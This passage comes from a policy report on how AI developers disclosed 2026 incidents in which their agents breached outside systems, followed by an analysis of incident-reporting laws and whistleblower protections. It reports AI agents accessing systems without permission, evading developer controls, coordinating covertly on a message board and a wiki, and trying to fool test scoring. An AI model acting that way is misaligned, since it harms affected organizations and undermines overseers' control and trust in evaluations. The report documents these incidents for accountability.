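| Google's Gemini and three companies | May | Late July | Date unclear | Unclear | September 18, after a newspaper report |

The agent got into the Medicare portal before dawn on June 19 in eastern Australia, when it was still June 18 in the United States. The Associated Press gives the date as June 18, after correcting an earlier report, while a timeline drawn from Australian government documents gives June 19. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post, counted 84 days between the breach and OpenAI's email, but the true gap is 83 days because that count mixes an American date with an Australian one.

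The dates of the wiki incident are harder to establish. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, wrote that the activity went undetected until late August. This can only mean undetected by the outside researchers, because the site's moderators were deleting the agents' pages in June, and OpenAI employees later said they had known for weeks.

Late detection alone can make an honest company look bad. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach, and Google learned of its incidents about two months after they happened. An outsider who hears in September about an incident from May or June can't easily tell whether the company hid it or hadn't noticed it.

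### Hugging Face and an account that kept growing

On July 16, Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had compromised its systems. According to OpenAI's August technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its research systems. On July 20, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face said it had found traces of OpenAI in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own models were probably responsible, and told the public on July 21.

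This was by far the fastest admission of the four, but it was not entirely voluntary. Hugging Face already had evidence that pointed to OpenAI, so OpenAI probably could not have concealed its role for long.

The statement OpenAI (2026) posted on July 21 described the findings as preliminary and promised more. It included thanks from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that other AI executives were demanding details, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions at a round table because the company was still investigating.

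OpenAI then released the rest of the story in stages:

- On July 28 it said that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more accounts in other tests.
- On August 5, at a security conference, its staff described how agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised message board, and said that the events leading up to the breach had begun in May.
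- On August 26 it published a 37-page technical report, which showed that employees had seen warning signs weeks before the attack.

The August report contained the most damaging facts. In late May an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff who investigated advised that the test could continue. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken control of a piece of internal software. They shut it down, and the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood what the messages between agents meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also highlighted a finding that the agents had been able to read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems.

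The June 27 alert closely resembles the one that the engineer with the freight bookings dismissed on Wednesday. OpenAI published the on-call decision despite the likely legal risk, and didn't name the people who made it, which is roughly consistent with a just culture. But it published this five weeks after its first statement, which had said only that OpenAI's security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". Someone who read that statement in July and the full report in August could reasonably wonder what else the company had known in July.

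One innocent explanation is that investigators rarely know everything after one day, and a company that waits until they do causes the problem that arose in Australia. Even the apparent motive for the attack changed with further investigation. In July OpenAI said the models had been trying to get the answers to a test. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed only the week of July 7 to 13 and concluded that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, in order to fool the scoring system.

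The additions still drew political scrutiny. In a July 31 letter to OpenAI, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) noted that the company had revealed the other compromised accounts a week after its first statement, and questioned how rigorously it monitored its tests. OpenAI had called its statement preliminary but had not said which questions were still open or when it would answer them. If it had, the later facts might have looked like scheduled updates.

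Readers could also check OpenAI's report against one from Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that Hugging Face had published its own analysis on July 29, with lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's report was almost all text and left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents. An affected organization that keeps good logs can limit what the AI company can leave out. But DseWiki's volunteer moderators could hardly have produced a similar analysis, and Services Australia did not know anything had happened.

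### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, which runs Australia's national health insurance system, Medicare, had a public website with overall statistics on health spending and drug subsidies, which researchers often used. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the system behind the website and retrieved non-public data. The government said the agent had not reached any personal information, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the data "not particularly sensitive". The agency has since published the data.

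The harm was therefore small, and most of the anger was about how OpenAI reported it. In November, at a senator's request, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that show how slowly the news spread. The table follows the account of those documents in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and adds two steps, on September 15 and 22, that Bot Mutiny took from The Guardian.

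| Date in Australia | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| June 19, 4–5 a.m. | The agent enters the portal | Nobody |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing past tests and training | OpenAI |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an inbox for tips from the public | OpenAI |
| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia's security team finds the email in a daily check | The security team |
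| September 14 | The team starts checking the claim, and its head mentions "a potential vulnerability" to colleagues | The agency's technology executives |
| September 15 | The team confirms the weakness and notifies the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency | The Directorate |
| About September 19 | The news reaches the center of government | The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and the AI Safety Institute |
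| September 22 | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details, and OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | Officials understand what the agent did |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | The public |

The public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to send the email, and the government took another 14 days to make an announcement.

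According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that the company waited 29 days to speak to those affected because it had "wanted to understand more of the facts" first. The engineer's managers might well have waited too in the case of the freight bookings, because people dislike having to correct a breach report.

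But the delay created a risk that OpenAI did not address in its explanation. The weakness its agent had used was still there when Services Australia tested for it on September 15, so anyone else who found it during those weeks could have used it too. OpenAI could have told the agency to fix the weakness before finding out why its agent had misbehaved. Despite the extra time, the email OpenAI finally sent was only five paragraphs long.

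OpenAI's choice of recipient made things worse. Security researchers normally report website flaws to an inbox like the one OpenAI used, and the email described a "security vulnerability" much as a researcher might. It did say that an OpenAI model had found the flaw and used it to read files, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The agency's staff treated the email like any other tip and checked whether the flaw existed. Nobody outside the agency knew for five days that an American company's AI had broken into a government system.

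Services Australia shares the blame for this. It took almost 36 hours to open the email and, by The Guardian's account, 12 days to ask OpenAI for details. But OpenAI could have used its access to the government to find a better contact. Marles, who was acting prime minister for part of September, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach, though Altman may not have known about it.

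Albanese announced the breach from New York after speaking to Altman by telephone. He said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to notify the government and that the way it had done so was unacceptable, according to Associated Press' *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). The government itself stayed silent for two weeks because officials needed time to work out what the agent had done, and OpenAI gave the same excuse for its delay. The released messages show that government staff worried the company would announce the breach before they were ready to.

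### The apology and the government's response

OpenAI apologized four days after Albanese's announcement. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company admitted that its models had accessed government websites without authorization and that it should have handled its response better. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company named four agencies whose systems the models had reached and set up a local taskforce on AI and cybersecurity. A week later, Information Age reported at least five affected federal and state government websites. The figures may be compatible, since one agency can run several websites, but a number that seems to rise after an apology does not help a company's credibility.

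Altman declined to appear before the parliamentary inquiry and sent Kwon, who began with another apology. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, reported that Kwon promised OpenAI would notify affected organizations immediately, update them regularly, and monitor its models more closely during training. OpenAI was also reviewing tests as far back as November 2025 for other breaches. Kwon said the company now understood that it should warn people early, even before it had all the facts.

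OpenAI said its review was using models to search about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. It also said it had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended. The public knows the names of only a few of these organizations. Direct notice gives each organization what it needs to protect itself, but it does not let outsiders judge how often these incidents happen or how serious they usually are.

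The Australian government closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. It also set up a taskforce and began reviewing its computer security, including why its agencies had not detected the breach. Albanese said investigators would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. Ministers are considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and the affair has strengthened their case for an AI safety law in 2027. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would welcome a reporting requirement.

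Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email. OpenAI searched its old records, found a breach nobody else had noticed, and told the victim. It did so late and badly, and ended up with a national scandal and a possible prosecution. A company that had never looked would have avoided both, which is a problem for anyone who wants companies to report honestly.

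### Two cases that reporters uncovered

The other two cases became public because outsiders found them. Over roughly two months, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a little-used German programming site that anyone could edit. They used its pages to share tips on cheating in the tests OpenAI was giving them. A group of independent researchers called the Nightingale collective worked this out from the edits. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to the company, which the researchers took as a sign that OpenAI employees had found out and intervened.

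*OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (Reuters, 2026) reported the company's confirmation on September 5, after Reuters had broken the story. Unnamed employees had told Reuters that they had known about the incident for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees. That denial doesn't cover executives, and the company did not say when it had learned about the wiki.

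OpenAI said in its defense that the event resembled misbehavior it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for which incidents to publish. It was right that there was no standard. The wiki was open to everyone, so the agents had not clearly broken into anything, and no US law required the company to report the event, although European law may have. If a company issued a press release every time a model misbehaved in training, readers would soon have trouble spotting the serious cases.

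This defense is weaker because two members of Congress, Representatives Greg Casar and Pat Ryan, had already written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar incidents. On September 7 the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki. Ryan wrote on X that the company had refused to answer him and Casar, and his post led Alex Bores, a New York legislator, to ask whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering Europe. Whether to disclose a borderline incident is a matter of judgment, but staying silent after someone asks about it directly looks much more like concealment. Later in September OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing such incidents.

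Google's case began in May, when its Gemini model broke into three companies' systems during a test. The model was supposed to attack an invented company, but that company shared its name with a real one. Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real. Irregular, the outside firm running the test, said it notified the AI companies concerned in late July. Google confirmed the incidents on September 18, after The Wall Street Journal reported them. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes a Google executive as saying that the company had contacted the affected organizations and worked with its testing partner on changes.

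Google had decided that the incidents did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). If that account is complete, Google's position is easier to defend than OpenAI's silence about the wiki, because the three companies knew, the testing firm had fixed the problem, and the same firm had told the other AI companies involved. Similarly, a hospital that tells a patient about a mistake does not usually tell the public.

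The reaction was still unfavorable. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) said in its headline that Google had "kept it quiet for months". According to Irregular's dates, Google had known for about seven weeks, and the rest of the time had passed before anyone told Google. If Google had published the dates itself in August, it could have made this distinction before the headlines appeared.

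### Was candor rewarded?

These cases don't show that companies face milder consequences when they come forward. OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack within a day of discovering it. Within five weeks, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company, and other states' attorneys general had told it to preserve documents. Google waited to confirm its incident, and Sabin's report on the confirmation mentioned an awkward comparison with its rivals but no subpoena or hearing.

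That comparison isn't a fair test of candor. The Hugging Face attack was much more serious than the Gemini incidents, because hundreds of agents took part over several days and reached the company's production systems. Officials would probably have investigated it regardless of how OpenAI behaved. Sabin was also writing on the day Google confirmed its incidents, before officials had much time to respond.

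Early disclosure seemed to help OpenAI's relations with the organizations most directly affected. Hugging Face publicly thanked OpenAI and worked with it on the investigation. METR, which depends on AI companies for access, praised OpenAI for setting "an excellent precedent" by sharing transcripts of what its agents had done. Australia's leaders, who had waited much longer to hear from OpenAI, responded less favorably.

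Companies also benefited from coming forward before a competitor did. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. By September, Sabin could describe Google as one of the only AI companies that had not disclosed such a breach. Its rivals' disclosures had made the lack of one from Google more noticeable.

Anthropic used this contrast in Sydney. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the inquiry that the company had searched for unauthorized access to Australian government systems and found none. He said it would have notified the government of a breach "within a matter of days or sooner", which Pearlman took as a dig at OpenAI. Orr's promise required no action from Anthropic at the time, since it had no Australian breach to report. Outsiders will learn whether it would keep that promise only if it has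 such a breach and they can find out when its staff first knew.

Nobody has evidence about AI companies comparable to the hospital disclosure studies. For now, an executive who finds an old breach in the logs has mainly OpenAI's experience in Australia as a guide. The executive could conclude from it that the company should call the victim the same day, or that it should stop searching the logs. Anthropic and OpenAI both told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. If every company had to report, those that disclosed incidents would at least not be doing so alone while their competitors kept quiet.

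## What must AI developers report by law, and who may see it?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California already required AI developers to report their most dangerous incidents, but state officials said the attack did not qualify. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. The European Union has its own reporting duty, which may not have covered the attack either, and US federal law imposes no general duty. California and New York withhold the reports from the public, which gives outsiders a reason to suspect concealment. But they don't stop officials from using a report against the company that sent it, so companies still have little reason to be candid.

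### Which incidents count

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to frontier developers. It defines these as companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or takes them, and this results in death or injury.
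- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

The second and fourth items depend on what "catastrophic risk" means. SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

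New York adopted the same four items in its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version tied reporting to harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. According to Fischer and Presta, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses essentially the same definition as the other two states.

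| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What companies must report | Critical safety incidents | The same | Essentially the same | Serious incidents, defined mainly by harm that has already happened |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Deadline in an emergency | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
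| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | The EU's AI Office |
| Near misses | Only deception that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | The same | Essentially the same | Not covered |
| Tests inside the company | Covered, except deception in a test designed to elicit it | The same | Essentially the same | The definition does not mention them |

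The Illinois deadlines and recipients come from the Illinois Senate Democrats, whose member Mary Edly-Allen sponsored the bill.

### Why the Hugging Face attack fell short

California officials said that the attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI. This is probably because the state's law, SB 53, requires developers to report stolen weights or loss of control only when someone is killed or injured, and nobody was in this case.

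The agents' conduct closely matches part of the definition of catastrophic risk, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the definition also requires a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The attack caused nothing close to that much harm, so it would be hard to argue that a catastrophic risk had materialized.

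It is less clear whether the item on deception applies. METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents were mainly trying to fool the system that scored their test, and someone could reasonably call that a deceptive technique against the developer. The exception for tests might not have exempted OpenAI, because it covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and this one apparently was not. But the law also requires a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it doesn't explain how to measure the increase. One expert could argue that agents able to break into a company unprompted are more dangerous than anyone had assumed. Another could answer that attacking a software platform to improve a test score is far from killing 50 people.

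Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition, which is substantially the same in all three states. The Medicare breach and Gemini's intrusions did even less damage than the Hugging Face attack, and the freight bookings would fall far short of the definition.

The definition also excludes some events that sound alarming. For example, the item on weights would not cover the theft of the most capable model's weights if nobody was hurt. SB 53 has a second, wider definition of a critical safety incident, which adds weight theft that causes property damage, but uses it only in the part that protects employees who raise concerns.

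### When the clock starts and what the report contains

Both states' reporting deadlines depend on when the developer learns of an incident. California gives the developer 15 days after it discovers the incident. New York gives it 72 hours after it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by August 12. If the breach had been a critical safety incident and both laws had been in force, New York's deadline would have passed by August 15 and California's by August 27, both before OpenAI sent its email on September 10.

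New York's rule makes it harder for a company to delay the deadline by putting off a decision. But it also gives legal importance to early suspicions, such as the alert the engineer dismissed on Wednesday, so staff have one more reason to leave them out.

In both states, the report form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to explain the cause, list earlier warnings or describe a repair, so the engineer's four-line report would be enough.

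A short first report makes sense, because OpenAI angered Australia by spending weeks on fact-finding. But neither state requires a fuller report later, though a developer that learns more may amend its first one. OpenAI made its most damaging admissions about Hugging Face five weeks after its first statement, and a company reporting under these laws could have stopped at the first statement.

The California and New York laws also don't require a developer to notify the organization that its model harmed. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. It reports other incidents to the state office. A shipping firm with eleven false bookings, or a foreign government with a breached website, would hear from the developer only if the developer chose to tell them or another law required it.

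### Europe's disputed duty

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, but it may not have had to.

The act defines a serious incident as an event that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in Sidhu and colleagues). Fischer and Presta observe that the attack arguably caused none of these. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they aren't binding.

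The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in 2025, complicates this further. Companies sign it voluntarily as a way to show that they comply with the act. It sets different deadlines for different kinds of harm, and signatories promise to send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. A signatory may therefore have promised to report an event that the act itself arguably does not cover. (The act has fixed deadlines of two, ten and 15 days, but they belong to a separate duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring.)

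By mid-October the AI Office had judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation into the incident. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still thought it unclear whether OpenAI had been required to report the attack. If the act did not cover the attack, OpenAI's report was voluntary, and the office would have a weaker basis for penalizing the company over missing details. If the act did cover it, the office can insist on a complete account, and other developers will know that a breach of someone else's computers is a reportable incident.

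OpenAI reported an event that the law may not have required it to report, and an investigation followed. A cautious company lawyer could draw the unfortunate lesson that voluntary reports invite investigation. But the office complained that OpenAI had disclosed too little, so the lawyer could also conclude that a report with little detail is riskier than a full one. Which lesson companies draw will probably depend on whether the investigation ends in a fine for the attack, a fine for the report, or a request for more information.

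The AI Office both receives the reports and enforces the duty to report, as the FAA did before NASA took over collecting pilots' reports. GovAI points out another gap in the EU rules, which do not require an independent investigation of an incident or require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

### What US federal law requires

Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad federal requirement for developers to disclose dangerous model behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm. Older laws cover some of the consequences. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company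 that misleads consumers about the safety of its products, for example by concealing a known security weakness.

These rules are poorly suited to the incidents of 2026. Google's investors were unlikely to regard Gemini's intrusion into three companies as material. The Australian government said the agent in the Medicare portal reached no personal information. Merken and Scarcella conclude that a company may have no clear duty to tell the public about alarming behavior it finds in a test.

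The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary commitments. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to four layers of controls and audits. "Super intelligence" is the government's current term for advanced AI.

In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The last three, on disclosure, are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government, and share information publicly. The recommended recipients are a broader group than in California or New York, where a developer has to tell only the authorities.

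The agencies' definition of a control incident is also much broader than the states' definition of a critical safety incident, because it requires neither injury nor catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack would clearly qualify, because agents took significant actions without being instructed to and overcame the limits OpenAI had set. The freight bookings probably would too, since the agencies' examples include unauthorized financial transactions and unauthorized contact with outsiders. But if an attacker had caused the bookings by hiding instructions on a web page, the agencies would consider the agent's actions instructed, and the event would not be a control incident.

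The agencies define a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". This definition would cover the freight test if the engineer had stopped it before it became a control incident. The standard is demanding for a company that runs thousands of tests, because each test that is missing a restriction on the agent's internet access could create a foreseeable risk.

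The guidance applies whether or not an incident affects anyone outside the company. But one of the agencies described control incidents more narrowly in its press release, as involving actions "with real-world impacts" (NSA, 2026). If an agent disabled its own monitoring inside a sealed test, that might count as a control incident under the guidance but not under the press release. A company that wanted to report as little as possible could use the press release's description.

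The guidance recommends that companies set up a channel through which outsiders can report incidents to them, which would help an organization like DseWiki. It also recommends that companies decide in advance how they will score an incident's severity. But the agencies list severity scores as an area for future work, so for now each company must invent its own scale, and two companies could score the same event differently.

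The government is also still working out how companies should share what they learn. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. Its summary, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists information sharing and the division of responsibilities between developers and users among the remaining tasks.

Companies face no penalty for ignoring the October practices, but California law could make federal guidance binding on developers that choose to follow it. The state's Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's own reporting rules, if it first finds that the federal reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that chose this option and then failed to meet the federal standard would violate SB 53.

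### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the federal FRONTIER Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require developers to report a critical safety incident to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department within 72 hours. It would apply to any company that trains a model above California's computing threshold, whatever the company's revenue.

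The bill borrows the states' term but removes several of their conditions. Developers would have to report unauthorized access to a model's weights even if nobody got hurt, and a loss of control regardless of how much injury or damage it caused. On a plain reading, an agent that escapes from a test and breaks into another company is out of its developer's control, so OpenAI would have had to report the attack. The bill does not specify how much misbehavior counts as a loss of control, and an agent that books real freight by mistake would be a harder case.

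The Commerce Department would have few ways to learn more than a developer reports. The bill requires a report to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and leaves any other contents to later regulations. It does not give the under secretary power to subpoena witnesses or demand documents. If a developer sent a four-line report, officials could ask for the logs, but the developer could refuse. The NTSB, by contrast, can compel testimony after a plane crash.

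Another part of the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. That power could prevent a disaster, but it would also raise the stakes of reporting, because a developer would be sending its account of a failure to the department that could suspend its most valuable product. The bill would not require officials to consider using this power whenever a report arrived. Only the independent organizations that monitor the largest developers (roughly five companies) would have to refer dangerous cases to the secretary.

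The FRONTIER Act had not become law by the end of November, when Fischer and Presta wrote that no federal law clearly required companies to report breakouts. If Congress passes it in its original form, it will override the reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois, including the yearly summaries that California and New York have promised. Developers will then apply a single, wider definition.

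### What developers decide for themselves

Until then, the developer's own staff make the most important decision, which is whether an incident meets the definition. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require them to tell anyone when they decide it doesn't. The state offices must review the reports that developers send, but they have no duty to look for incidents that developers didn't report.

Members of the public in both states may also file reports, so officials may learn about an incident that a developer did not report. But the offices do not have to review these reports, and outsiders must know about an incident before they can report it. Services Australia, unlike Hugging Face, did not know.

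Illinois has added a stronger check by requiring annual audits by independent third parties. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) describes this requirement as the first of its kind. An auditor who can read a developer's internal incident records might notice an incident that the developer should have reported to the state, but only if staff had recorded it candidly.

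California and New York also give a company's own promises some legal force. Large frontier developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and they can face a penalty for not following it. A company that promised in its framework to report control incidents or near misses might therefore have to do so. The rule may also encourage vague frameworks, because companies that promise less have less to comply with.

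Both states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. This limits what a developer can claim in public after an incident but doesn't require it to make a public statement.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for failing to report. OpenAI said it was spending more than that every two days to search its old records for other breaches. Every frontier developer in California and New York has to report, but these fines apply only to the large ones. A startup that had trained a model above the computing threshold but earned less than $500 million would have to report, but would not face these fines if it didn't.

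### Who may read a report, and who may use it

California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so neither state has to release a report to a journalist who requests it. The EU's AI Act also applies confidentiality rules to what developers send the AI Office. Outsiders still sometimes learn that a report exists, as when the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it one about the German wiki.

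| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public access to reports | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt, including copies sent to other government bodies | Confidentiality rules apply |
| Summaries | Anonymized totals every year from January 2027 | Anonymized totals every year from January 2028 | No regular summary required |
| Highest fine for failing to report | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
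| Limit on using a report against its sender | None | None | None in the reporting duty |

The California Legislature justified the secrecy by saying that publishing reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is a sensible reason to withhold a description of a security hole that others could still use. It is weaker once the developer has fixed the hole, but the exemption has no end date. The Air Force and NASA also argue that secrecy makes people more candid. California's legislators did not make that argument, and their law does not include the protections that would go with it.

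A developer's report can therefore reach the attorney general, the official with the most reason to use it against the company. In New York and California, the attorney general brings the lawsuits that impose fines. New York's office must consider sending reports to the attorney general, and California's emergency office may share them with other state agencies and the federal government. In Illinois, the report goes directly to the attorney general.

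Private lawsuits present a similar problem. The exemptions stop members of the public, including researchers trying to prevent further incidents, from getting a report through a records request, but they do not create a safety privilege. Both laws preserve people's rights and remedies under other laws. If the owner of the delayed cargo sued, a court could still order the developer to give them its copy of the report and the engineer's notes behind it.

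Prosecutors could also find a candid report useful. Fischer and Presta doubt that the main federal hacking law fits an agent acting by itself, because prosecutors must prove that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission. But according to Merken and Scarcella, the Justice Department could argue that a company recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct. The best evidence of that would be a statement like the engineer's about Wednesday or OpenAI's admission about the June alert.

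Several other kinds of document are exempt from public-records requests. Large developers must send California and New York summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries could show whether a company had worried about its agents before an incident, but both states exempt them. California also exempts reports from employees who raise safety concerns. Reports that outsiders file with the states are exempt too, although the outsiders can publish them elsewhere.

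The public can instead expect a yearly summary. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's list of required agency reports, lists January 1, 2027, as the first due date. The Office of Emergency Services must combine and anonymize the information about incidents and send the summary to the legislature and the governor. In such a small industry, even a short description might identify the developer, which gives officials a reason to write very little.

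The summary will cover only critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed. If officials apply the definition to other cases as they did to Hugging Face, the summary for 2026 could contain no incidents. Readers could not tell whether developers had no critical safety incidents or had decided not to report them.

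## What protection would make AI staff and companies report candidly?

A regulator usually learns of an AI incident only after an employee writes down what happened and the company decides to report it. If they report candidly, the engineer with the freight bookings could lose her job, and her company could face fines, lawsuits and the suspension of a product. Lawmakers have so far done more to protect the engineer than the company, though much of what she knows falls outside that protection.

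### What an employee can report in California

The whistleblower chapter of California's SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. An older California law protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, which now includes SB 53.

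LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, identifies several gaps in the law. "Covered employees" could mean a large share of a company's staff or only a few members of its safety team, and a court may have to decide. The law leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models. Because a catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 people or $1 billion in property, an employee who foresees 49 deaths may have no protection. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* quotes an advocate who had wanted broader rules and complained that the final text was "winnowed down to only certain people".

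SB 53 probably would not protect the engineer if she took her long report to the attorney general. She is probably a covered employee, because she checks tests of AI agents, but eleven freight bookings are not a catastrophic risk, and her company breaks no California reporting rule by not disclosing them. She would be in a better position if her company were a large developer and had promised in its published safety framework to report control incidents. Breaking that promise would violate SB 53, and any employee may report a violation.

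Whistleblower laws are also mainly designed for people who report someone else's conduct. Under SB 53, a covered employee who sues must first show that her disclosure contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons. This rule helps when the company's motive is in dispute. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI fired an executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders have no good way to tell who is right.

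The rule helps the engineer less with her own mistake on Wednesday, because her company could show that it disciplines everyone who ignores an alert, whether or not they admit it. SB 53 therefore protects what she writes about that mistake less than what she writes about her manager's decision to postpone the safety work. For protection when she reports her own mistake, she depends on her employer's just culture policy, if it has one.

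Large developers must also let covered employees report dangers and violations anonymously inside the company. The employee gets monthly updates on the investigation, and the company's officers and directors see the reports and responses every quarter, except for any officer or director the employee has accused. LawAI notes that the law's standards are inconsistent, because an employee needs only good faith to use this channel but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. An employee who reports an honest but poorly founded worry could have no claim under SB 53 if their name leaks and the company retaliates.

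The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a business with more than $500 million in revenue, but the employee can also sue for damages. Much will depend on whether officials can understand the reports. The attorney general's office has announced it is hiring an AI expert, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*.

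### OpenAI's exit agreements

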